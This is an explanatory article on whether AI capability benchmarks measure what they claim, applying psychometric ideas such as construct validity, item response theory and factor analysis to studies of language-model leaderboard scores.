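# Do AI Capability Benchmarks Measure What They Name? Evidence from Score Relations and from Solution Processes

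## Benchmarks, capabilities and two kinds of validity evidence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The well-known benchmark GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share of problems for which its final answer exactly matches the stored one. Companies publish such scores when they release a model, and readers mostly take them to show how capable the model is at reasoning, coding or medicine.

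For about a century, psychometrics, the science of testing, has also had to infer traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety, from test scores. Researchers can use two kinds of evidence to judge whether a test measures what it names: how its scores relate to other measures, and how test-takers solve its items.

### What the claim assumes

The claim "this model scores 90% on a reasoning benchmark, so it reasons well" combines an observation with two inferences. The observation is that the model answered, say, 900 of 1,000 items correctly. The first inference is that it would also do well on items outside the benchmark, such as problems with different wording, problems on other subjects, and problems that come up during a job and have no answer key. The second is that it got the 900 right answers by reasoning.

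Anyone who accepts the claim therefore has to believe that the items fairly sample the problems that call for reasoning, that a system could not get most of them right in another way, such as by remembering them, and that a model with a higher score would reason better outside the benchmark. The score alone does not show whether any of these beliefs is true.

GSM8K shows how a benchmark score can support one interpretation better than another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the benchmark into a phenomenon ("multi-step mathematical reasoning"), a task (short answers to word problems) and a metric (exact match). GSM8K's creators described its problems as useful for probing informal reasoning and noted that some of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension. The problems also require arithmetic, so the creators gave their own model a calculator. When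 other researchers later tested models on new questions of the same type, scores fell significantly. Bean and colleagues interpret the drop as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test questions or close variants of them. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that extending the interpretation to "logical reasoning" requires more clarity.

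In the original claim, "reasoning" is a construct, meaning a capability that a benchmark's makers say it measures but that nobody can observe directly. Theorists dispute whether a construct must also be a real cause inside the test-taker. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. Validity is a property of that interpretation, so the same GSM8K items can have a good deal of validity as a test of school arithmetic problems and much less as a test of logic.

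### How psychologists arrived at construct validity

For a long time, psychologists judged a test's validity by a single correlation. They gave people the test, independently measured the outcome they wanted to predict (the external criterion), and correlated the two. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls this a criterion-oriented study. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) dates the method's dominance to 1920–1950 and quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

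One problem with Guilford's rule is that two things can correlate for the wrong reason. Shepard borrows an example from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion, in which arm length correlated with packing speed on an assembly-line task only because the testers had seated everybody at an arbitrary distance from the materials. Moving the chairs would presumably have removed the correlation. Another problem is that a trait such as anxiety has no single outcome that everyone would accept as the trait itself, so there is nothing to correlate the test with.

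A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on test validity between 1950 and 1954 and distinguished four types. Content validity applied to tests that describe performance on a defined universe of tasks, predictive validity to forecasts, concurrent validity to new tests meant to replace more cumbersome ones, and construct validity to inferences about unobservable traits. Cronbach and Meehl's paper supplied the theory for construct validity. On their account, a test gains support when its scores relate to other observations in the way that a theory of the trait predicts. They called the web of predicted relations a "nomological network".

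The division of validity into separate types did not last, at least in theory. By the 1970s Cronbach was writing that "one validates, not a test, but an interpretation of data". If that is right, every use of a test involves an inference that needs support, whatever type of test it is. Accordingly, in a 1989 handbook chapter, Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service defined validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. Actions need considerably more support. Suppose a school uses a readiness test to decide which children should wait a year before kindergarten. Shepard argues that the school needs more than a correlation between the test and later school performance. It needs evidence that low-scoring children who wait do better than they would have done without the extra year. The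 studies she cites found no academic benefit from waiting and some emotional harm.

Messick writes in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that "validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such." Scores depend on the items, the respondents and the setting, so whether they mean the same thing in a different population is an empirical question. Even if there is evidence that a licensing exam measures clinical knowledge in medical graduates, its validity for language models needs separate evidence, because models have encountered the material differently.

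Messick also classified the ways an interpretation can fail, and his terms apply to AI benchmarks almost unchanged. A test has construct underrepresentation when it leaves out important parts of the construct, as a test of quantitative reasoning would if it had only algebra problems. It has construct-irrelevant variance when scores also depend on something outside the construct. This can make the test too hard for some test-takers, as when poor readers take a history exam written in difficult prose, or too easy. Messick's example of irrelevant easiness is a reading-comprehension passage that some examinees already know well, and benchmark contamination is the same problem on a larger scale.

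Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a legitimate part of a test of "mathematical power", the broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. AI benchmarks raise a similar question when they require answers in a rigid format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. Whether a model that fails to produce the format also lacks the capability depends on how the benchmark's makers defined the capability.

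The professional code for testing in the United States is the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the association publishes jointly with two other bodies. The 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence:

- Test content: do the items cover the domain? Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would be a poor guide to how the model copes with large numbers.
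- Response processes: how do test-takers reach their answers? If people solve "quantitative reasoning" items mainly by picking up hints from the wrong options, the score does not measure reasoning in the intended sense. The example comes from Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*.
- Internal structure: do the items hang together in the way the scoring assumes? A single total presupposes that it makes sense to add the items up.
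- Relations to other variables: do the scores go with other tests and with outside outcomes as they should?
- Consequences: what happens when people act on the scores?

Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, point out that older editions of the Standards did not explicitly name response processes as a source of validity evidence, although interest in how people answer test items is as old as the idea of validity.

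### Embretson's distinction

In a 1983 paper, the American psychologist Susan Embretson split construct validity into two parts. She was unhappy that the evidence Cronbach and Meehl had in mind could only accumulate once a test existed. Test makers could use it to learn what they had built, but it was little help in designing the test. She sets out the two parts again in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, a later chapter on computer-generated test items.

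Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that test-takers use when they work on the items. Researchers gather process evidence about it by modeling how people solve the task, varying features of the items, and checking whether difficulty and response time change as the model predicts.

Nomothetic span concerns which other tests a test's scores correlate with, which outcomes they predict, and how strongly. It shows how useful the test is for measuring differences between people. This is evidence from score relations, and it overlaps heavily with the evidence Cronbach and Meehl described.

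Embretson's example is the matrix puzzle, which is common in intelligence tests. The test-taker sees a grid of figures with one cell empty and picks the figure that completes it. In the puzzle she prints, each figure is an X inside an outer shape. The X changes in width across each row and in boldness down each column, and each outer shape appears exactly once in every row and column. The test-taker has to find all three rules to fill the empty cell.

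In 1990, Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell published a theory of how people solve these puzzles. According to the theory, people try simple rules first and move to complicated ones when those fail, so they have to keep track of what they have already tried. Puzzles with more rules, or higher-level rules, therefore demand more working memory. Puzzles also get harder when the figures do not correspond directly, for instance when some entries are empty, and solving these draws on a capacity for abstraction. The researchers supported the theory with a computer simulation, eye-movement recordings and experiments on the puzzles. Embretson added features for how hard the figures are to make out: whether they overlap, fuse or appear distorted.

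This account explains why one matrix puzzle is harder than another, and it does not involve correlating matrix scores with anything else. People who do well on matrix puzzles also tend to do well on other reasoning tests, but the eye-movement recordings could not have established that.

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with one row for each test-taker and one column for each item, with a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one. The average of a column shows how easy that item is, and the average of a row is that test-taker's score. Process evidence explains why some items are easier than others, while evidence from score relations connects differences in test-takers' scores to differences in other measures of them.

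| | Process evidence | Evidence from score relations |
|---|---|---|
| Embretson's term | Construct representation | Nomothetic span |
| What differs | Items | Test-takers |
| Typical study | Change a feature of the items and see whether difficulty follows | Correlate scores with other tests and outcomes |
| What it explains | Why some items are harder than others | How test-takers who differ on this test differ elsewhere |

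Embretson did want the two kinds of evidence to connect. A test maker who understands the puzzles can include both many-rule and abstract items to draw on working memory and abstraction together, or leave out the abstract items to target working memory alone. She expects the narrower test to correlate with fewer other measures, so a theory of the items yields a testable prediction about the scores.

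Besides the external criterion, evidence from score relations has two standard forms. Convergent evidence consists of high correlations between measures intended to capture the same construct. Discriminant evidence consists of lower correlations between measures intended to capture different constructs. Neither form is sufficient alone. Suppose that two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across a set of models, and that both also correlate at 0.9 with a benchmark of medical knowledge. These correlations are no reason to prefer the label "coding" to "whatever larger and newer models have more of". According to Messick, convergent findings count for a construct to the degree that discriminant findings rule out its rivals. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built a study design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, on comparing the two kinds of correlation, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually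 Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

### Having one without the other

Researchers can know a lot about how a test's scores relate to other measures without knowing what it takes to solve the test. Intelligence testing was in this position for decades. Yang and Embretson write that factor analysis, the field's main statistical method, produced enormous knowledge of how mental traits relate to one another but little about what the traits consist of. Such tests are still useful. An employer who only wants a forecast doesn't need a theory of the items, as long as the conditions that produced the correlation stay the same. Guion's example of the chairs shows the risk of relying on the correlation if those conditions change.

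The opposite case is a test whose items are well understood but whose scores correlate with nothing else. Designers can produce such a test by basing a new type of item on a cognitive theory. They can then predict how hard each item will be before anyone has shown that people who do well on these items also do well at anything else. Embretson says that a new item type designed with her own method would need early studies of its correlates.

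Scores can also fail to correlate with other measures when test-takers differ too little. Shepard gives the example of the written driving test, which sets a minimum. She would not expect scores to predict who drives safely among people who have passed. This is no objection to the test, since everyone in that group has the basic knowledge it requires, such as what a stop sign means. The same applies to an old AI benchmark on which every current model scores 98%. Its items may still require the same abilities as before, but the scores now vary too little to correlate with much.

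Correlations of this kind are specific to a population of models, so two different values for the same pair of benchmarks can both be correct. Almost any two benchmarks will correlate highly across a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones, because the large models are better at nearly everything. The same two benchmarks may correlate only weakly among this year's leading models.

Process evidence also depends on who is taking the test. Carpenter, Just and Shell studied people. A matrix puzzle with four rules may strain human working memory without straining anything comparable in a language model. The four rules might be easy for the model and the picture format hard. The features that predict difficulty for people are a reasonable first guess for models, but researchers have to test that guess on models.

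### Correlations, factors and item response models

Most studies of score relations start from a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. Rank correlation uses only the order. Say that five models score 91, 84, 70, 62 and 40 on one benchmark and 55, 58, 41, 20 and 33 on another. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the one and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other. Spearman's formula takes the difference in rank for each model, squares it and adds up the squares (here 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4), and then computes

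ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

where n is the number of models. Ranks suit benchmarks because the distance between two percentages rarely means the same thing at different points of the scale. Going from 40% to 50% may take much less than going from 88% to 98%. The price is that a rank correlation treats a lead of half a point, which could well be noise, exactly like a lead of thirty.

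With many benchmarks there are too many correlations to read one by one (56 benchmarks make 1,540 pairs), and researchers turn to the common factor model. It treats each score as a sum of two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The analyst estimates one factor value for each model from all the benchmarks at once. Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores follow the factor. The remainder is the part of a score that the factor does not explain. If the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. When one factor accounts for much of the shared variation across many different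 tests, researchers call it a general factor.

The equation does not specify what a factor represents. If the coding benchmarks load on one factor and the medical benchmarks on another, the factors may reflect coding and medical capabilities, or they may reflect test format, for instance if all the coding benchmarks require a program that runs and all the medical ones are multiple choice. Psychometricians call similarity between scores that comes from a shared test format a method effect. A factor that reflects format fits the data just as well as one that reflects a capability.

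Factor models of this kind work with whole-test scores. Item response theory (IRT) goes down to the single answer and gives the probability that a certain test-taker gets a certain item right. The simplest version has one parameter per item, its difficulty. It carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and Wright (1978), in *The Rasch Model for Test Construction and Person Measurement*, recommended it to school testers as the easiest of these models to understand and to use. Write θ for the test-taker's ability and b for the difficulty of the item. Then

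P(right answer) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty sit on the same scale and only the difference between them matters. For a test-taker of ability 1 and an item of difficulty 0, the difference is 1 and the probability is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is exactly 50%. If the same test-taker meets an item of difficulty 2, it drops to 27%.

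The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which multiplies the difference:

P(right answer) = e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

Discrimination is how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, test-takers of ability 1 and −1 have an 88% and a 12% chance of answering correctly, so a single answer is fairly strong evidence of which of them gave it. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, their chances are 62% and 38%, and a single answer is only weak evidence.

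IRT can compare test-takers who answered different items, because its estimate of ability accounts for how hard the items were. But this "ability" is only the number that makes the observed answers most probable. Even when the IRT model fits very well, that number can partly reflect familiarity with the test questions.

In ordinary use IRT estimates a difficulty for every item from the answers alone, and the number comes with no explanation. Embretson's step was to replace it with a formula made of the features in the cognitive theory. She reports a test of this on 90 matrix puzzles, three versions each of thirty blueprints. The estimated equation for difficulty was

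b = −2.142 + 0.715 × (number of rules) + 0.784 × (abstract) − 0.748 × (fusion) − 0.373 × (distortion)

A puzzle with one rule and none of the other features has a predicted difficulty of −1.43, while one with four rules and an abstract correspondence has a predicted difficulty of 1.50. With the companion equation for discrimination, these values give a test-taker of ability 1 a 96% chance of solving the easy puzzle and a 35% chance of solving the hard one. Both predictions can be made before anyone attempts either puzzle.

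Embretson judges the predictions with an index of fit whose baseline is a model that treats all puzzles as identical. A model with a separate difficulty and discrimination for each of the 90 puzzles scores 1.00, and the equations built from the features reached 0.74. A model with separate values for each of the thirty blueprints reached 0.94, so puzzles from the same blueprint behave much alike, but the blueprints differ in ways the theory has missed. In the equation for discrimination, the number of rules had almost no effect, but fused, distorted or overlapping figures lowered discrimination. Puzzles that are hard to see distinguish good reasoners from poor ones less well, which is what one would expect if eyesight is not part of the construct. Embretson's remedy is to draw the figures without fusion and distortion, and a table of correlations between tests would not have shown her that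 these were the features to remove.

### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

Bean and colleagues provide the broadest picture of how much of this work benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Each paper was coded by one expert against a list of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

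Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The bar was low, since using real-world tasks or arguing that the design captured what users want was enough. Bean and colleagues elsewhere describe the same 53.4% as papers that "justify" their benchmark. Comparisons with something outside the benchmark were rarer: 35.2% of the papers compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, 32.4% with a human baseline and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. A comparison with a similar benchmark is only half of what Messick would want, because it doesn't show whether the scores correlate just as strongly with benchmarks of something else.

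Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. Correlations between scores are also hard to interpret when nobody has measured the noise in those scores.

The benchmarks often lacked an agreed definition of the construct they were meant to measure. Of the papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Together, these shares imply that roughly 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. For the rest, it would be difficult to say which other measures the scores should agree with to provide convergent evidence.

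Human exams and other pre-existing sources supplied material for 38.2% of the benchmarks, so any validity evidence that came with those exams was based on human candidates. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and it stops at 2024. Still, the coding error would have to be very large for the true figure to be a majority rather than 16.0%.

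Psychologists invented the standard but do not reliably meet it either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a nomological network, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

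## The general factor in language model leaderboards

Factor analysis needs many test-takers who have all taken the same tests, and public leaderboards supply them for AI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ran a leaderboard to which developers had submitted 3,862 language models by March 2024. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated these models like participants in an intelligence study to find out whether a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

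People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed a common factor behind it, *g*, for general intelligence. Human scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

### 591 models and twelve tests

Many entries on the leaderboard were near-copies, because developers often take an existing model, train it a little further or merge it with another, and upload the result. Ilić and Gignac used clustering and model-name comparisons to cut the sample to 591 models. Looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

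The study used twelve tests, three for each of four abilities from the standard theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Nine of the tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The others were GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene) and Winogrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence).

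All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, well above the human figures.

Ilić and Gignac did not find the four abilities as separate factors. Their model with four ability factors beneath a general one produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a model with a general factor for all twelve tests and one narrower factor for the reading and knowledge tests. The correlations between tests suggest why the four-factor model failed. HellaSwag and a test of elementary mathematics both counted as fluid reasoning, but they correlate at only 0.45, while HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with Winogrande, which counted as reading. By the standard of convergent and discriminant evidence, these correlations give little support to the label "fluid reasoning", and Ilić and Gignac call their tests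 of it acceptable at best.

The correlations are higher than in people partly because models can answer thousands of items without getting tired. Their scores therefore contain little random error, which would lower the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered only verbal and mathematical ability, not spatial ability or memory. But even the verbal parts of a human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so neither explanation seems to be enough.

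Ilić and Gignac also compared the general factor with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The correlation was 0.54, and the rank correlation was 0.62. Scores on the factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Most of these models were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters, and they solved 18% of the GSM8K problems on average, so they are far weaker as a group than today's leading models.

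### Intelligence or achievement

The question in the paper's subtitle is whether the factor indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Intelligence here means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and achievement means doing well at what one has learned. A test of intelligence therefore needs novel items, which are hard to guarantee for a model trained on a large part of the internet. In earlier work, Gignac and a co-author had argued that the evidence for language models favours achievement.

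The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised the same issue in 2011, after IBM's Watson, which was built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, beat two of its champions. Detterman proposed that experts write a new set of intelligence tests, and that a computer should count as intelligent only if it could pass them without anyone giving it data or algorithms for those tests after they were written. Ilić and Gignac think that language models meet this condition to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train on benchmarks, but they also cite evidence that models often fail to generalise what they have learned. They leave the question open and call the factor "artificial general ability".

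Suppose the models in one population differ mainly in how well they solve new problems, and those in another differ mainly in how much of the relevant text they have absorbed. Both populations would produce positive correlations between benchmark scores and a strong general factor, so more correlations of the same kind would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers would need items that are certainly new to the models, or evidence about how the models reach their answers.

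### One factor, two, three or eight

Other researchers found different numbers of factors in similar analyses. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.56. They extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method suited to small samples gave nearly the same three groups.

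Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. They used two language models to propose names for the factors, such as "Domain QA" and "Social / Ethical Judgment". Leaving out 30% of the models changed the factors little. However, some factors are weakly defined. The highest loading on the social and ethical factor, for example, is only 0.38.

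*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores with the largest variance. The first component covers about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is barely larger than chance would produce. It gives positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or acts over many steps, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

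| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | Fit of competing models | One general factor and one narrower factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
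| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | Comparison with random data | One large component and one borderline |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single test contributes. That threshold is 1/44 of the variance (2.3%) with 44 tests and 1/12 (8.3%) with 12, so smaller factors pass when there are more tests. Maimon and colleagues say that their eight factors are a compromise and that they do not claim to have found the one correct number.

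The analysts also made different assumptions about how factors relate. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. An analyst can factor-analyse correlated factors and may find a general factor above them, so "three abilities" and "one general factor" can describe the same table of scores. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so a general tendency to do well is spread across them and cannot appear as a correlation between them.

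The choice of models may also affect which factors appear. Burnell and colleagues' sample mixed models that had only learned to predict text with models that had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Tuned models scored lower on the language modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50 with tuning) and higher on the reasoning factor (0.44). A sample of only tuned models would have much less of this contrast, so the language modelling factor might disappear. All 60 of Maimon and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned. The language modelling factor may also partly reflect how it was measured, since at least three of its four tasks use the same unusual unit, bits per byte.

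Correlations also run higher when the models come from a wide range of years, as Epoch AI warns. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models by release date and ran a component analysis on four benchmarks within each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that models built to reason at length had begun to diverge from the rest. But the last figure rests on only four models, and with four models the first component always accounts for at least a third of the variance. A larger study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), still found a single factor across 96 configurations of leading models in July 2026, though on different benchmarks.

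### A single capability scale

Epoch AI has turned the general dimension into a scale, the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The index is meant to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, including models released so far apart that the older benchmarks are too easy for the newer models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's accuracy rises roughly linearly with its capability, except on benchmarks that are far too hard or too easy for it, where it scores 0% or 100%. Epoch AI explains that the current version of the index uses item response theory, treating whole benchmarks as items. Two models can then be compared through a chain of other models and benchmarks that connects them.

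The index assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI justifies this assumption with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These same figures are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities, at least across this population.

### How much of the factor is model size?

Large models do better on nearly every benchmark, so the general factor may only be an indirect measure of size. Kearns (2025) investigated this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the second version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. The leaderboard listed 4,576 models, and Kearns kept the 4,395 with complete results.

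The tests were 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because no language model at the time beat the average human rater on them. In one, the model answers questions about a table of penguins; in another, it detects sarcasm; and in "Web of lies", it works out who is telling the truth. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The lowest, between questions about sports and "Web of lies", was 0.11.

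For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, starting at the score that guessing would earn. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. A model's residual is its actual score minus its predicted score, so it is positive when the model does better than its size would suggest. The average correlation between the residuals of different tasks was 0.48.

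A partial correlation does the same job with three numbers. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.74 with each other and that each correlates at 0.80 with size. If size were the only thing connecting them, they would correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, by the same multiplication rule as for factor loadings. The actual correlation exceeds that by 0.74 − 0.64 = 0.10. Size also explains 0.80² = 0.64 of the variance in each test, so 0.36 of each is left over. Dividing the leftover connection by the leftover variance gives

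(0.74 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.10 / 0.36 ≈ 0.28

These two tests would therefore be only weakly related among models of the same size. This result depends heavily on how closely the tests correlate with size. If each correlated with size at 0.54 instead, the result would be (0.74 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.63. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 in Kearns is much closer to this second case. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because models that are good for their size at one task tend to be good for their size at others.

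### A confounder or part of the capability

Whether to control for model size depends on how size raises scores. Among schoolchildren, vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate partly because older children do better at both. To find out whether good readers are also good at arithmetic, a researcher should compare children of the same age. But a measure of how well a child reads should not be adjusted for age, because nine-year-olds do read better than six-year-olds.

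If larger models score higher because they solve problems better, size is a cause of the capability, and removing its effect from the scores also removes real differences between models. If they score higher because they memorised more leaked test questions, size is a confounder that raises scores without raising the capability. Kearns's correlations are consistent with both explanations. Testing models on new questions could help distinguish the two, as it helped reveal likely contamination in GSM8K.

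Adjusting for model size helps test for separate capabilities under either explanation. If, among models of equal size, scores on mathematics tests still correlate more with each other than with scores on history tests, that provides some discriminant evidence for a separate mathematical capability. Most companies do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and Zhu adjusts for release date instead.

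### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, treats size as a cause of capability. It combines ordinary factor analysis, which allows for error in each score but does not use size, with another existing method.

The other is the observational scaling law, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with the first three principal components of a table of benchmark scores, and used these to predict performance on other tasks. They assumed that within a family of models, such as the various sizes of Llama 3.1, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Principal components have no error term, so if one benchmark's wording lowers certain models' scores, that effect is included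 in the estimate of their capabilities.

The structured capabilities model keeps the error term and adds an equation for each capability:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

Two models of the same size can therefore differ in capability, and equally capable models can get different scores. Kearns also transformed the scores to make the S-shaped relation between capability and score linear.

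Ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tasks. Of the 19 tasks, 15 loaded most heavily on this factor, and language model size explained 47% of its variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, a stand-in for size that disappears once the statistical model includes size explicitly.

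Another of Kearns's results counts against that conclusion. Factor analysis of the *transformed* scores, still without model size, gave factors that explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. The large factor had already split before size was added, so the transformation must have caused most of the split. The split also doesn't rule out a general factor, because the factor model lets its factors correlate. Adding size improved two indices that reward simpler factor models but slightly worsened the direct measures of fit.

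Kearns also compared how well the methods predict scores, leaving out one task at a time. For each method, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to fit how those capabilities relate to it, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone.

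Structured capabilities did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference comes from a single task, "Temporal sequences", without which the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods outperformed size alone by a much larger margin. If the dominant dimension were merely a stand-in for size, benchmark scores should not have predicted the missing task so much better than size did.

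### Why one factor need not be one ability

Even if a general factor reflects more than model size, it may not reflect a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of correlated scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Psychologists have known for more than a century that psychometric *g* can exist without psychological *g*.

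Godfrey Thomson made the point in 1916 with what became known as the sampling model. Imagine that the mind consists of 100 small, independent processes, and that each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will then have about 36 processes in common. If all processes matter equally, the correlation between two tests is the shared number divided by the number each test uses:

36 / 60 = 0.60

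Every pair of tests correlates at around 0.60, and a one-factor model with loadings of about 0.77 fits the scores well. Yet the example contains no general ability, only 100 separate processes, with tests that overlap in which ones they use. To reach the correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to use 73 of the 100 processes. That is plausible for benchmarks, since nearly all of them require a model to read an English question, recall facts and keep to an answer format.

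In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of arithmetic lessons, and arithmetic in turn helps with science. By adulthood the abilities correlate, even without a common cause. In a language model, this would have to happen during training, when learning one skill might make another easier to learn.

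Language models' scores on different benchmarks may rise together because companies decide what their models should be good at, an explanation with no close human parallel. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, tasks that look unrelated depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but customers want all of them, so developers with enough money improve them all at once.

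Epoch AI takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is slight because that component is so close to noise. Burnell and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models were better at reasoning and worse at predicting text points the same way. That should not have happened if developers could only raise or lower one general ability. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they were not trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general dimension. Outsiders would find this difficult because they do not know what the models were trained on.

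### Capabilities that leave no factor

Factor analysis can also miss real abilities. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the three-factor study, now belongs to the ADeLe Team, which rejects the method for AI. The team points out that factors come from differences between test-takers. If nearly all models have a capability, or nearly all lack it, it explains none of the differences in their scores, and the analysis will not find it.

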